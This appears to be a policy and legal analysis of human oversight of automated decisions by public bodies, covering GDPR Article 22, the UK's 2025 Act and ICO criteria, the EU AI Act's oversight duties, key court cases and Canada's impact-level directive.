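*Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends human control over a system's purpose, limits and morally significant classifications, but not over its every action. In a benefits office, this suggests the relevant human is the manager who chose the model and set its threshold. A caseworker can fairly be held responsible for ignoring a letter in the file, but not for the 490 honest people the model flagged.

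### Respecting the person's dignity

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments in which some people objected that algorithmic decisions were arbitrary, relied on generalisations, or were an indignity. According to the argument from dignity, someone is treated as an object when a machine decides about them and as a person when a human does.

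Huq distrusts the word "dignity", which US Supreme Court justices have used in at least five senses. If it refers to how people feel about machines, those feelings may change. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may eventually ask for decisions by AI.

Huq also denies that human decisions are more respectful. A claimant may have to discuss an embarrassing problem with a powerful stranger, who may rush the case or dislike them. A machine doesn't judge them in that way, which may matter to people who already feel stigmatised for claiming benefits. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that human failings don't settle the matter, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Those considerations are a reason to want an official who listens. A refusal that an unseen official approves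 in a few seconds is no more respectful than an automated one. Some claimants will prefer not to meet anyone, so an office could respect their dignity by letting them choose.

### Giving the person someone to argue with

Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. As her case illustrates, the person affected may have information the system lacks, and they need a chance to present it to someone who can understand it and change the decision.

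Huq objects to each step. New facts are irrelevant if the law has already fixed which facts count. Who appeals may depend more on wealth, education or social class than on who has been wronged. And officials can't easily tell honest appellants from dishonest ones, so they will grant some appeals that should fail. Huq would spend the money on better data and testing the whole system, and suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision".

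Better data would help future applicants, but someone who has lost their housing assistance can't wait for the next version of the model. A mix-up between two people may also be too rare for any test of the whole system to find. Even where the law specifies which facts matter, the agency can have one of them wrong, as the errors in the Harris County records show. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for both an individual right to contest AI decisions and regulation of the whole system. This combination seems the better answer. Huq's point about who appeals is a reason to make appeals easy and to tell people when software played a part in the decision.

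This reason doesn't require a human in the original decision. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) thinks that right, as it exists in EU data protection law, has failed on all counts, from accuracy to dignity, and proposes human involvement "before, after, and above the loop" instead.

### A necessary part of the decision, or a check on it

Baum and Laux's distinction between people in the loop and people on the loop helps match these reasons to actual jobs. They call the first role constitutive, because there is no decision without that person, and the second corrective.

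A judge who receives a risk score before sentencing has a constitutive role, because there is no sentence until the judge passes one. The judge can hear the defendant, consider unusual circumstances and give reasons, which serves most of the five purposes. But the judge is poorly placed to find faults in the risk tool. A court can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so many false positives go undetected. The judge's independence may also weaken. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has used a warning system for so long that it shapes the clinician's own judgement of what is dangerous, even when the clinician overrides it. They would ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the system.

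A caseworker who signs lists of decisions also has a constitutive role if no decision is issued without the signature. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan like this for unemployment benefits in Nevada. An AI tool reads the hearing transcript and evidence and recommends a ruling. A human referee then signs or revises it, and the department investigates any disagreement. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. That leaves the referee little time to find what the tool missed, and the prospect of an investigation is a reason to sign without revising. Every ruling needs the referee's signature, but the referee may contribute nothing to its content and would be an obvious person to blame if the ruling is bad.

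If the office instead sent out every refusal on the list at five o'clock except those the caseworker had removed, the caseworker's role would be corrective. When the caseworker was ill, the office would refuse claimants whose files nobody had looked at.

A supervisor who monitors automatic payments and can press a stop button has a corrective role too. The supervisor may notice that refusals have doubled overnight, which a caseworker with one file would miss, but can't fit decisions to individuals or hear their arguments. If each payment goes out within seconds, pressing the button protects only later cases. Baum and Laux count someone as an overseer only if they are prepared for the task and can monitor the system and intervene well enough to reduce its risks substantially. A supervisor who doesn't know what a normal day looks like doesn't meet that definition, even with a stop button.

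The classification depends on where one draws the boundaries of a process, as Baum and Laux acknowledge. For example, DWP's reviewers are necessary to a refusal but have no part in the automatic approvals. The classification is useful in practice because it exposes conflicts between roles. An agency may ask the caseworker who signs the decisions to oversee the system as well. The caseworker must then check a process they are part of, and may share the habits of the others involved in it. If nobody else can monitor individual cases, Baum and Laux recommend that someone not involved in those decisions review the overall pattern, and that the software show the caseworker where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

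## When a decision counts as made by a machine alone

A caseworker who signs every refusal on a list without opening a file is a necessary part of each decision in Baum and Laux's sense. But data protection law in the EU and the UK may still treat those decisions as made by a machine alone. The law gives people extra rights when a machine alone makes an important decision about them. These rights don't apply if an official played a real part, so agencies have good reason to describe their software as decision support. Courts and regulators have had to work out when that description is true.

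### The parts of Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 protects people from decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* gives the former UK version, which differed little from the EU's.

A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or legal status, such as the refusal of a benefit or a visa. Losing the chance of a job or a loan may not change a person's legal status, but it can affect them just as much. A film recommendation normally has neither kind of effect.

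The word "solely" in Article 22 causes most of the difficulty. If any human involvement were enough, an agency could avoid the article by having someone approve every decision without considering it. According to a 2019 summary of European and British guidance by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, reviewers should not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They must weigh it up and interpret it, and have the "authority and competence" to go against it.

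A decision by a machine alone is lawful under Article 22 in three situations:

- it is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent

In the first and third situations, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In the second, the law that authorises the decision must provide the safeguards. Public offices mostly have to rely on the second, because someone who depends on a benefit can hardly refuse consent freely. For sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, the organisation needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

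### When a score is already the decision

Many systems produce scores that a different organisation acts on. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, sells lenders an estimate of how likely a person is to repay. One applicant who was turned down by a lender asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it had not made a decision, because it only informed lenders, who made their own.

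In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected that argument. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The Court wanted to close a gap in applicants' access to an explanation. If the lender alone had counted as making the decision, the applicant could have asked the lender to explain it, but the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to explain a decision that wasn't its own. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has complained.

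The judgment leaves two questions open for a public office. The first is how much reliance on a score counts as strong. An official who refuses nearly everyone with a high risk score may be following the score, or may be finding good independent evidence in nearly every file. The second is whether the same reasoning applies when one agency both calculates the score and makes the final decision. The gap is smaller in that case, because the claimant can direct every question to the same agency. But if the official adds nothing to the score, the final decision is still automated, and the agency is responsible for both steps.

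The Court ruled on what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check rated the customer as a poor risk. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The Court held that the company must explain which of the person's data it used and how, in terms the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty. Telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result could be enough.

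A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. A fraud unit has stronger grounds for secrecy than a phone company, because the GDPR lets national law restrict people's rights for purposes such as preventing crime. Even so, the Court's method would be better than letting a department decide for itself what to withhold, because someone independent would see the details.

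### Token review at Uber

Dutch courts and regulators have examined decisions at the ride-hailing company Uber, whose European headquarters are in Amsterdam. In one case a human review amounted to very little, and in another there was no review.

Drivers from the UK and Portugal went to court after Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that members of a specialist risk team had made the decisions, and in 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted this. The court of appeal overturned that finding in April 2023, calling the human contribution "not much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, or that anyone had heard the drivers' side first. The court did not accept the existence of a review team as proof of review, so organisations that rely on reviewers, including public offices, have to be able to show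 what those reviewers did.

The later case led to a much larger penalty but is less informative about token review. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, reports that its Dutch counterpart fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Software had suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently closed accounts over low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", so it did not have to decide how much intervention would have been enough. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. Uber is appealing. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the company says people now take part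 in these decisions and drivers can challenge them.

### The proposed amendment

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The most important change was to the first exception, which a company can at present use only if automation is "necessary" for a contract. That is hard to argue if an employee could do the job. Under the proposal, it would no longer matter that a human could have made the same decision. This would help banks and employers most, but would do little for a benefits office, since its decisions rest on legislation and not on a contract with the claimant.

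The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, moved in the other direction. *Assessment of the first draft*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise text deleted the rewrite and left Article 22 as it was. EDRi welcomed the deletion and urged governments not to reopen the matter. The Council agreed its position on the data protection part of the package on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). EDRi's analysis came months earlier, so it is evidence of the direction of the talks but doesn't establish what the final position says about Article 22. The existing article remains the law until the Council and the European Parliament adopt an amendment.

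### The UK's version since February 2026

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has already replaced the UK's copy of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The old article allowed a machine to make a significant decision alone only if one of the three exceptions applied. Now an organisation generally needs only an ordinary legal ground for using the data, plus safeguards.

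Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.

Article 22B keeps stricter rules for sensitive data. A machine may decide alone using such data only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law calls for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. A disability benefit depends on health data, so an office could automate refusals only if it met one of these conditions. Article 22B also bars fully automated significant decisions that rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", a list of pre-approved purposes for using data.

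Under Article 22C, the organisation must give people information about the decision and let them put their side of the case, ask for a human to step in, and challenge the result. The information must concern their own case, and Slaughter and May, a law firm, points out that repeating a general privacy notice would not satisfy the ICO's draft guidance. If DWP refused advances automatically, it could not rely on the general notice in its privacy charter. Requests that DWP might refuse go to an employee, so these rights don't apply to a refusal as long as the employee's involvement is meaningful. They do seem to apply to DWP's automatic approvals, because the article is not limited to unfavourable decisions, though few claimants will want to contest a payment.

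Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying whether certain kinds of process count as having meaningful human involvement. This could settle doubtful cases quickly, but it could also let a government classify a weak form of review as meaningful.

Police forces and other law enforcement bodies follow a parallel set of rules, which cover only decisions with adverse effects. They can withhold the safeguards where necessary, for example to protect an investigation, if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The intelligence services face a much weaker test for human involvement. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision would fall outside that definition if an officer could have intervened,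 even one who never has.

### What the regulator counts as meaningful

The Act doesn't define "meaningful". The most detailed official interpretation is ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance of 31 March 2026, in which ADM stands for automated decision-making. It sets out five criteria. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
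- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer has to meet these criteria in each case, and the organisation should record how. Applied to a benefits office, the draft would lead to results like these:

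| What happens | Solely automated? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An official checks one refusal in 20 before the letters go out | Yes, for the other 19 | Nobody reviewed them |
| An official reviews every refusal a week after payments stop | Yes | The decision has already taken effect |
| An official types in the claimant's details and the system decides | Yes | Entering data is not reviewing a decision |
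| A manager sets the threshold and the system does the rest | Yes | The manager acted before there was a case to consider |
| A trained official reads each file and the score, and is free to reject the score | No | The official can change the outcome |

The second row depends on the difference between human *involvement* and human *intervention*. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* explains that involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision and determines whether the special rules apply. Intervention is a review that people can ask for afterwards, if those rules do apply. A good appeals process can therefore satisfy one of the safeguards, but the original decision still counts as automated.

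The draft is less helpful on what counts as a decision. The ICO would exclude software that applies a rule a human has already set, such as a till that rejects one type of payment card. This exclusion should not cover software like that used in Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme, because comparing someone's income records and concluding that they owe money is an evaluation of personal data. An agency running a similar scheme might still argue that it does, and the ICO could prevent this by adding an example of a hand-written rule that produces a debt or a penalty.

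The criteria have already exposed a problem in recruitment. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* looked at employers who use software to score job candidates. The evidence suggested that the software did more than support managers, although most employers thought that was its only role because managers saw the scores and chose whom to take forward. In one case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager reads the green applications carefully, reads some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a manager clicks the button each time.

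Whether a decision is automated depends on the individual case, and the same manager using the same tool can make both automated and non-automated decisions. The candidates who get the least human attention are also the ones who are rejected, and they are the ones with a right to the safeguards. The ICO lets employers either review every candidate properly or accept that the process is automated. The second option may be more honest for an office with thousands of applications and few staff. Candidates would at least learn that software had rejected them and could ask for a human to review the decision.

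The draft guidance could still change. Consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026. On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In mid-November its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The final guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

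### Why presence is not enough

The Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed the same problem in September 2026. It concluded that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement or intervention (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*), because the reviewer needs to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. A reviewer may have full authority to disagree and still never do so, because the score has already influenced what they look for in the file.

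Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must also have permission and power to act on an independent view in the time available. An official with 90 seconds per file may have every formal power the ICO lists but too little time to use any of them.

Withholding a model's output from reviewers can make them more independent but less informed. DWP hides the risk score from the employees who check advances, and doesn't tell them whether the model selected a request. This protects their independence well, but an employee who doesn't know that a model was involved can't allow for its limitations. The ICO's fourth and fifth criteria also seem to be written for a reviewer who sees the output and understands it. It would be sensible to read them as allowing blind review, provided the employee has all the evidence about the claim and decides it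 afresh. The final guidance ought to say so, because otherwise agencies may show staff the score just to comply.

The Committee asked for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, and the government had two months to reply. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

### When the software only advises

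Once an official's involvement is meaningful, the safeguards in Article 22C no longer apply, however much the software influenced the result. English public law may fill part of the gap. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that officials have a duty to inquire into the software they rely on. (This is not the American scholar Huq, who argued for well-calibrated machine decisions.)

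The duty comes from a 1970s dispute about schools. Tameside council, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives, which don't select pupils by ability. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools and had to choose pupils for them within a few months. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

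In the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not informed himself adequately, because he had not found out whether the council could manage reasonably well without them.

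Samiul Huq would apply the second question to software. An official who relies on a risk score should inquire into the claimant's circumstances and whether the system is suitable and reliable for this kind of decision. The more the official relies on the score, the further the inquiry should go. Browne Jacobson, a law firm that advises councils, similarly says that a council may struggle to defend its decision if it can't explain where key data inputs came from or how good they are.

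This would matter in practice for systems that public bodies buy. Many of the vendor FactSheets that American public bodies collected contained no performance results. A British council that refused housing based on a product documented this way, without asking how often it was wrong, would have known as little about the product as the minister knew about Tameside's options.

The duty is modest, however. In a later case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly up to the authority to decide what to ask and how far to inquire. Judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. In *Balajigari*, the Court of Appeal reaffirmed that having the relevant information matters more when the authority has wide discretion.

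Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that such a forgiving test is adequate for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because information about a system's reliability becomes central once an official depends on the system. Courts would accept Huq's approach more easily, since it requires no new standard, but claimants would still find their case hard to prove. Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, notes in the lecture *AI and Public Law* (2025) that courts reviewing official decisions don't ordinarily order disclosure of documents or hear expert witnesses. A claimant must first find out that a model was used, and may then need both documents and expert evidence to show that it is unreliable.

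### Laws that look at discretion instead

Sales also raises the prior question of whether an agency has the legal power to automate at all. When Parliament gives an official discretion, the official must consider each case on its merits and may not follow a policy blindly or let someone else decide. Sales suggests that using a system for discretionary decisions may therefore be unlawful unless that official oversees it. The system could still sort cases or raise warnings. Sales made this argument in a lecture rather than a judgment, and it will take litigation to show how far courts agree.

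German law makes a similar idea a fixed rule. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Discretion means choosing between several lawful outcomes, while a margin of judgement is the latitude courts leave an authority when it assesses some broad legal terms. A computer might issue a permit that everyone who meets three listed conditions must receive, but it couldn't decide alone whether to waive one of them.

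The main advantage of this approach is that a lawyer can apply it by reading the statute before the agency buys anything, and nobody has to find out later whether reviewers were paying attention. Finland adopted a comparable limit in 2023, allowing automated decisions only in matters that need no case-by-case assessment. Sweden's general law on administrative procedure, by contrast, permits automated decisions without excluding discretionary ones.

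A rule without discretion can still produce a wrong decision if the facts are wrong. Calculating a debt from someone's income leaves no room for choice, yet Robodebt issued debts that people did not owe. German law partly addresses this by requiring an authority that uses automation to consider relevant information from the person that the automatic procedure would miss. Section 35a is also narrower than it first appears. Social benefits have their own provision, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, which permits full automation where there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case and doesn't mention discretion. And because section 35a covers only fully automated decisions, an authority can avoid it by having an official sign the decision. Whether the official had a real part in the decision is then a question under Article 22.

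## How human oversight is written into rules for public bodies

Under section 35a, an official's signature can take a decision outside Germany's limits on automation. Many other governments rely on a human to make automated decisions acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts that call for human oversight of algorithms in the public sector, and sorts them by what the human is supposed to do.

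| Approach | Texts | Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by a machine | 20 | All laws or bills | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Stress the official's discretion | 14 | One law, three guidance documents and ten texts about American risk tools | Canada's directive on automated decisions |
| Require meaningful human input | 7 | Two laws or bills and five guidance documents | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

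### Three ways to put a human in the rules

Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions have spread from the EU to countries such as Brazil, Kenya and South Africa. Besides the problem of token review, Green objects that these restrictions don't cover most of the algorithms that cause public concern, because a human usually already makes the final decision in criminal justice and child welfare. Twelve of the texts let people request human review after a decision, but many of those affected don't know they can, and the decision may already have harmed them.

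Texts in the discretion group state that officials are free to disagree with the system. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a tool to score reports of possible child neglect, answers critics by pointing out that supervisors "have full discretion over call screening decisions". The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin used similar reasoning when they let judges consult risk scores at sentencing. In these cases discretion is a reason to allow the tool, so the justification depends heavily on whether officials use their discretion well.

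Seven of the texts call for "meaningful" human input, in recognition that a person can be present and contribute nothing. Green finds three common elements in them: the reviewer must be able to disagree with the system, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information without depending on the output. None of the texts defines "meaningful" precisely, but the British regulator's 2026 draft guidance goes some way towards a definition by setting out five criteria.

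The totals don't show how common each approach is worldwide, because Green searched for recent laws and also collected documents about two controversial kinds of American risk tool. Those documents make up ten of the 14 texts in the discretion group. In this collection, calls for meaningful input appeared in legislation less often than restrictions on machine-only decisions did. All 20 texts with such restrictions are laws or bills, while five of the seven that call for meaningful input are guidance.

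Green concludes that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore give governments false confidence in flawed tools. The first claim depends on evidence from experiments and real programmes. The second depends partly on what the rules require, because a rule that made agencies prove their oversight worked would create less false confidence. Several important rules have been introduced or changed since Green's survey.

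### What a provider must build in

The EU AI Act puts its main rule on oversight into the design of the product. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to develop high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. A provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

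- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

A company that sells a fraud model to a benefits office might meet the first requirement by supplying error rates for different groups of claimants and a display that shows when the number of flags suddenly rises. To help reviewers interpret a flag, it might list the facts that contributed most to it. An override has to work in the payment software too, because otherwise the old flag could still block the money after a reviewer clears the claimant.

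The Act's requirement for a stop button that halts the system in a "safe state" is harder to apply in a benefits office than to a machine with moving parts. Halting the model there could mean that every payment goes out unchecked or that none goes out at all. The provider and the office would have to choose between these in advance, and only the first is safe for people with no other income.

Article 14 does not require a human to decide each case, so having a supervisor who watches automatic decisions and can intervene could satisfy it. Article 22 of the GDPR may still forbid the automatic decision. The provider must enable the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which also gives it some latitude.

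The provision on automation bias is unusual for a product law because it names a psychological weakness, but it requires only that people be able to remain aware of it. An on-screen warning might meet this requirement, even if reviewers read it and still accept every flag. The provider has limited influence over how carefully reviewers work, since it doesn't set their targets or decide how many files they get.

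### What the office must staff

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. A public body that deploys an AI system can't meet this duty just by buying one with a good override function.

The article doesn't mention time, which Crick treats as a condition of meaningful review. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. A regulator could reasonably read "necessary support" to include enough time to do the job, but the text doesn't specify this.

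Deployers have other duties that make oversight easier to check. They must monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that they find is missing from the EU's database. Deployers must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, with separate rules for law enforcement.

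The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If an audit begins or a claimant challenges a refusal after nine months, the log may no longer exist. Even a complete log may record only when the reviewer agreed with a flag, not whether they opened the file first.

Staff who are not appointed overseers now have weaker protection against poor training. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed this to a duty to support the development of AI literacy, without guaranteeing any individual a particular level. Article 26 of the Act still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent and trained, but if the office names only a manager as overseer, the caseworkers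 who see the flags each day may fall under the weaker duty.

### Two people for a biometric match

The Act's strictest human check applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

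How much the second person helps depends on whether the two people really check "separately". Suppose each of two officers wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4% of them. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, both will confirm 12% (0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, using the earlier formula for pairs of auditors). Some correlation is likely, because the same blurred image or close resemblance can mislead both officers. It will be higher still if the second officer can see that the first has already confirmed the match.

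The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, set a fairly low standard for independence. Recital 73, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people who verify a match to come from the same organisation and to include the person operating the system. It also suggests that an automatic record of the two verifications could be enough, although such a record would not show whether either person checked the match properly.

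The two-person rule has a large exception for public bodies. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these settings, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

Article 26 sets other limits on police who search recorded footage for a person's face. They may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. For a targeted search for a suspect, they generally need authorisation within 48 hours at the latest from a judge or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding. They must also document each use in the police file and send annual reports to the regulators. The authorisation gives an outsider a reason to look at the case, but it covers only whether the police may search, and a properly authorised search can still return the wrong person.

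### A later start

The general duty to support staff's AI literacy already applies, but Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind a benefits office or its suppliers. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed their start from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates depend on the kind of system and when it first came into use.

| System | When the oversight duties apply |
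|---|---|
| New system for a listed use, such as benefits, recruitment or policing | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older system whose design changes significantly after the relevant date | After the change |
| Older, unchanged system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older, unchanged system | No date |

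A system counts as older if the provider lawfully supplied or put into service at least one unit of the same type and model before the relevant date. A city could buy a fraud model in 2028 and use it without these duties until August 2030, provided another customer had the same design in 2027. The rule also gives an agency a reason to leave an old system unchanged, because a substantial redesign, even one that a fairness test showed was needed, could bring the full set of duties forward by more than two years.

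The delay is easier to defend for providers than for deployers. A company may need a technical standard to know how to document its product, but a public body doesn't need to wait for one to train its reviewers or give them authority to disagree. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written a guideline that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

### The passenger-data judgment

A 2016 EU directive requires human review of automated matches in airline passenger data. Under the directive, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit. Software compares the data with police databases and with criteria fixed in advance to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff must review each positive match individually, by non-automated means, before the unit passes it on to the police or another authority.

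A Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of these rules. In June 2022 the EU Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly, partly because of the number of false matches. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that the software was wrong about at least five out of six of the people it identified.

This figure shows that the reviewers didn't simply accept the software's matches, since they rejected most of them, but it doesn't show how many wrong matches they let through. When most matches are wrong, a careful human check is necessary but may still leave many errors. Suppose that 500 of 600 matches are wrong, and reviewers keep all 100 correct matches and reject 90% of the wrong ones. They pass on 150 people, and 50 of them, or one in three, are wrongly matched. Even if reviewers reject 98% of the wrong matches, about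 one in 11 of the people they pass on is wrongly matched.

The Court therefore specified how the review should work. Each unit must give its staff clear and objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in the crimes covered, and for checking that the result isn't discriminatory. It must document its processing, including the reviews, so that supervisors can check whether they were lawful. If the reviewer's conclusion differs from the automated result, the authorities that receive the result should prefer the reviewer's conclusion where appropriate. They may not take an adverse decision based on the automated result alone.

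The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, including the criteria or their weights, without human intervention. It reasoned that such systems can be so opaque that nobody can tell why they produced a match, which would make individual review pointless. The AI Act is more permissive and allows complex models if the provider supplies suitable ways to interpret them. The Court was interpreting a directive about passenger data, so it did not ban machine learning elsewhere, but its reasoning is relevant to any office that wants a caseworker to check a score nobody can explain.

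People must also be able to understand how the criteria and the software work so that they can decide whether to go to court, though the unit doesn't have to reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure. If they sue, the judge must generally be able to examine the criteria and the evidence.

### Canada's four levels

Canada scores an automated system before deciding how much human involvement to require. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers most federal departments and any system they use to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that this includes systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. The directive is therefore harder to avoid than a ban on solely automated decisions, because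 it still applies when an officer signs off on the result.

The directive divides systems into four levels, from little impact on people to very high impact. In the 2023 text, the main safeguards rise like this:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
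| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, and a way to verify completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

Levels III and IV also require specific points at which a human can intervene before the final decision. Departments can meet the peer-review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Otherwise they must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department that commissions a review selects the reviewers, who may include a contracted vendor. Even a review from outside the department may therefore not be fully independent.

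The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that determines a system's impact level. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce that risk, worth up to 77. A system reaches Level III at 51% of the possible risk points. But if the department earns at least 80% of the points for risk reduction, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score.

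This deduction can remove the requirement for a human decision. A system with 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, is in Level III. If the department scores at least 62 of the 77 points for risk reduction, the system's score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to Level II. The department may then let the system decide alone, and no longer needs the deputy head's approval. The measures that earned the deduction, such as consultation, good data and privacy safeguards, may be worthwhile, but they can't detect an error in a particular applicant's file.

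The weighting also means that the severity of a decision doesn't by itself guarantee human involvement. Questions about the system's impact on people, the economy and the environment account for 52 of the 169 points, slightly fewer than the 55 for data. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no other risk points would score 31%, which is Level II. This is an extreme case, since real systems will pick up points elsewhere. Departments are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so uncertainty about a risk lowers the score, whereas a cautious assessment would raise it.

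The department has to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publish the result, which lets outsiders see and challenge the answers. When a department uses proprietary software, the directive also requires the government to keep the right to test it and to authorise outside parties to audit it, which is access that many audits lack.

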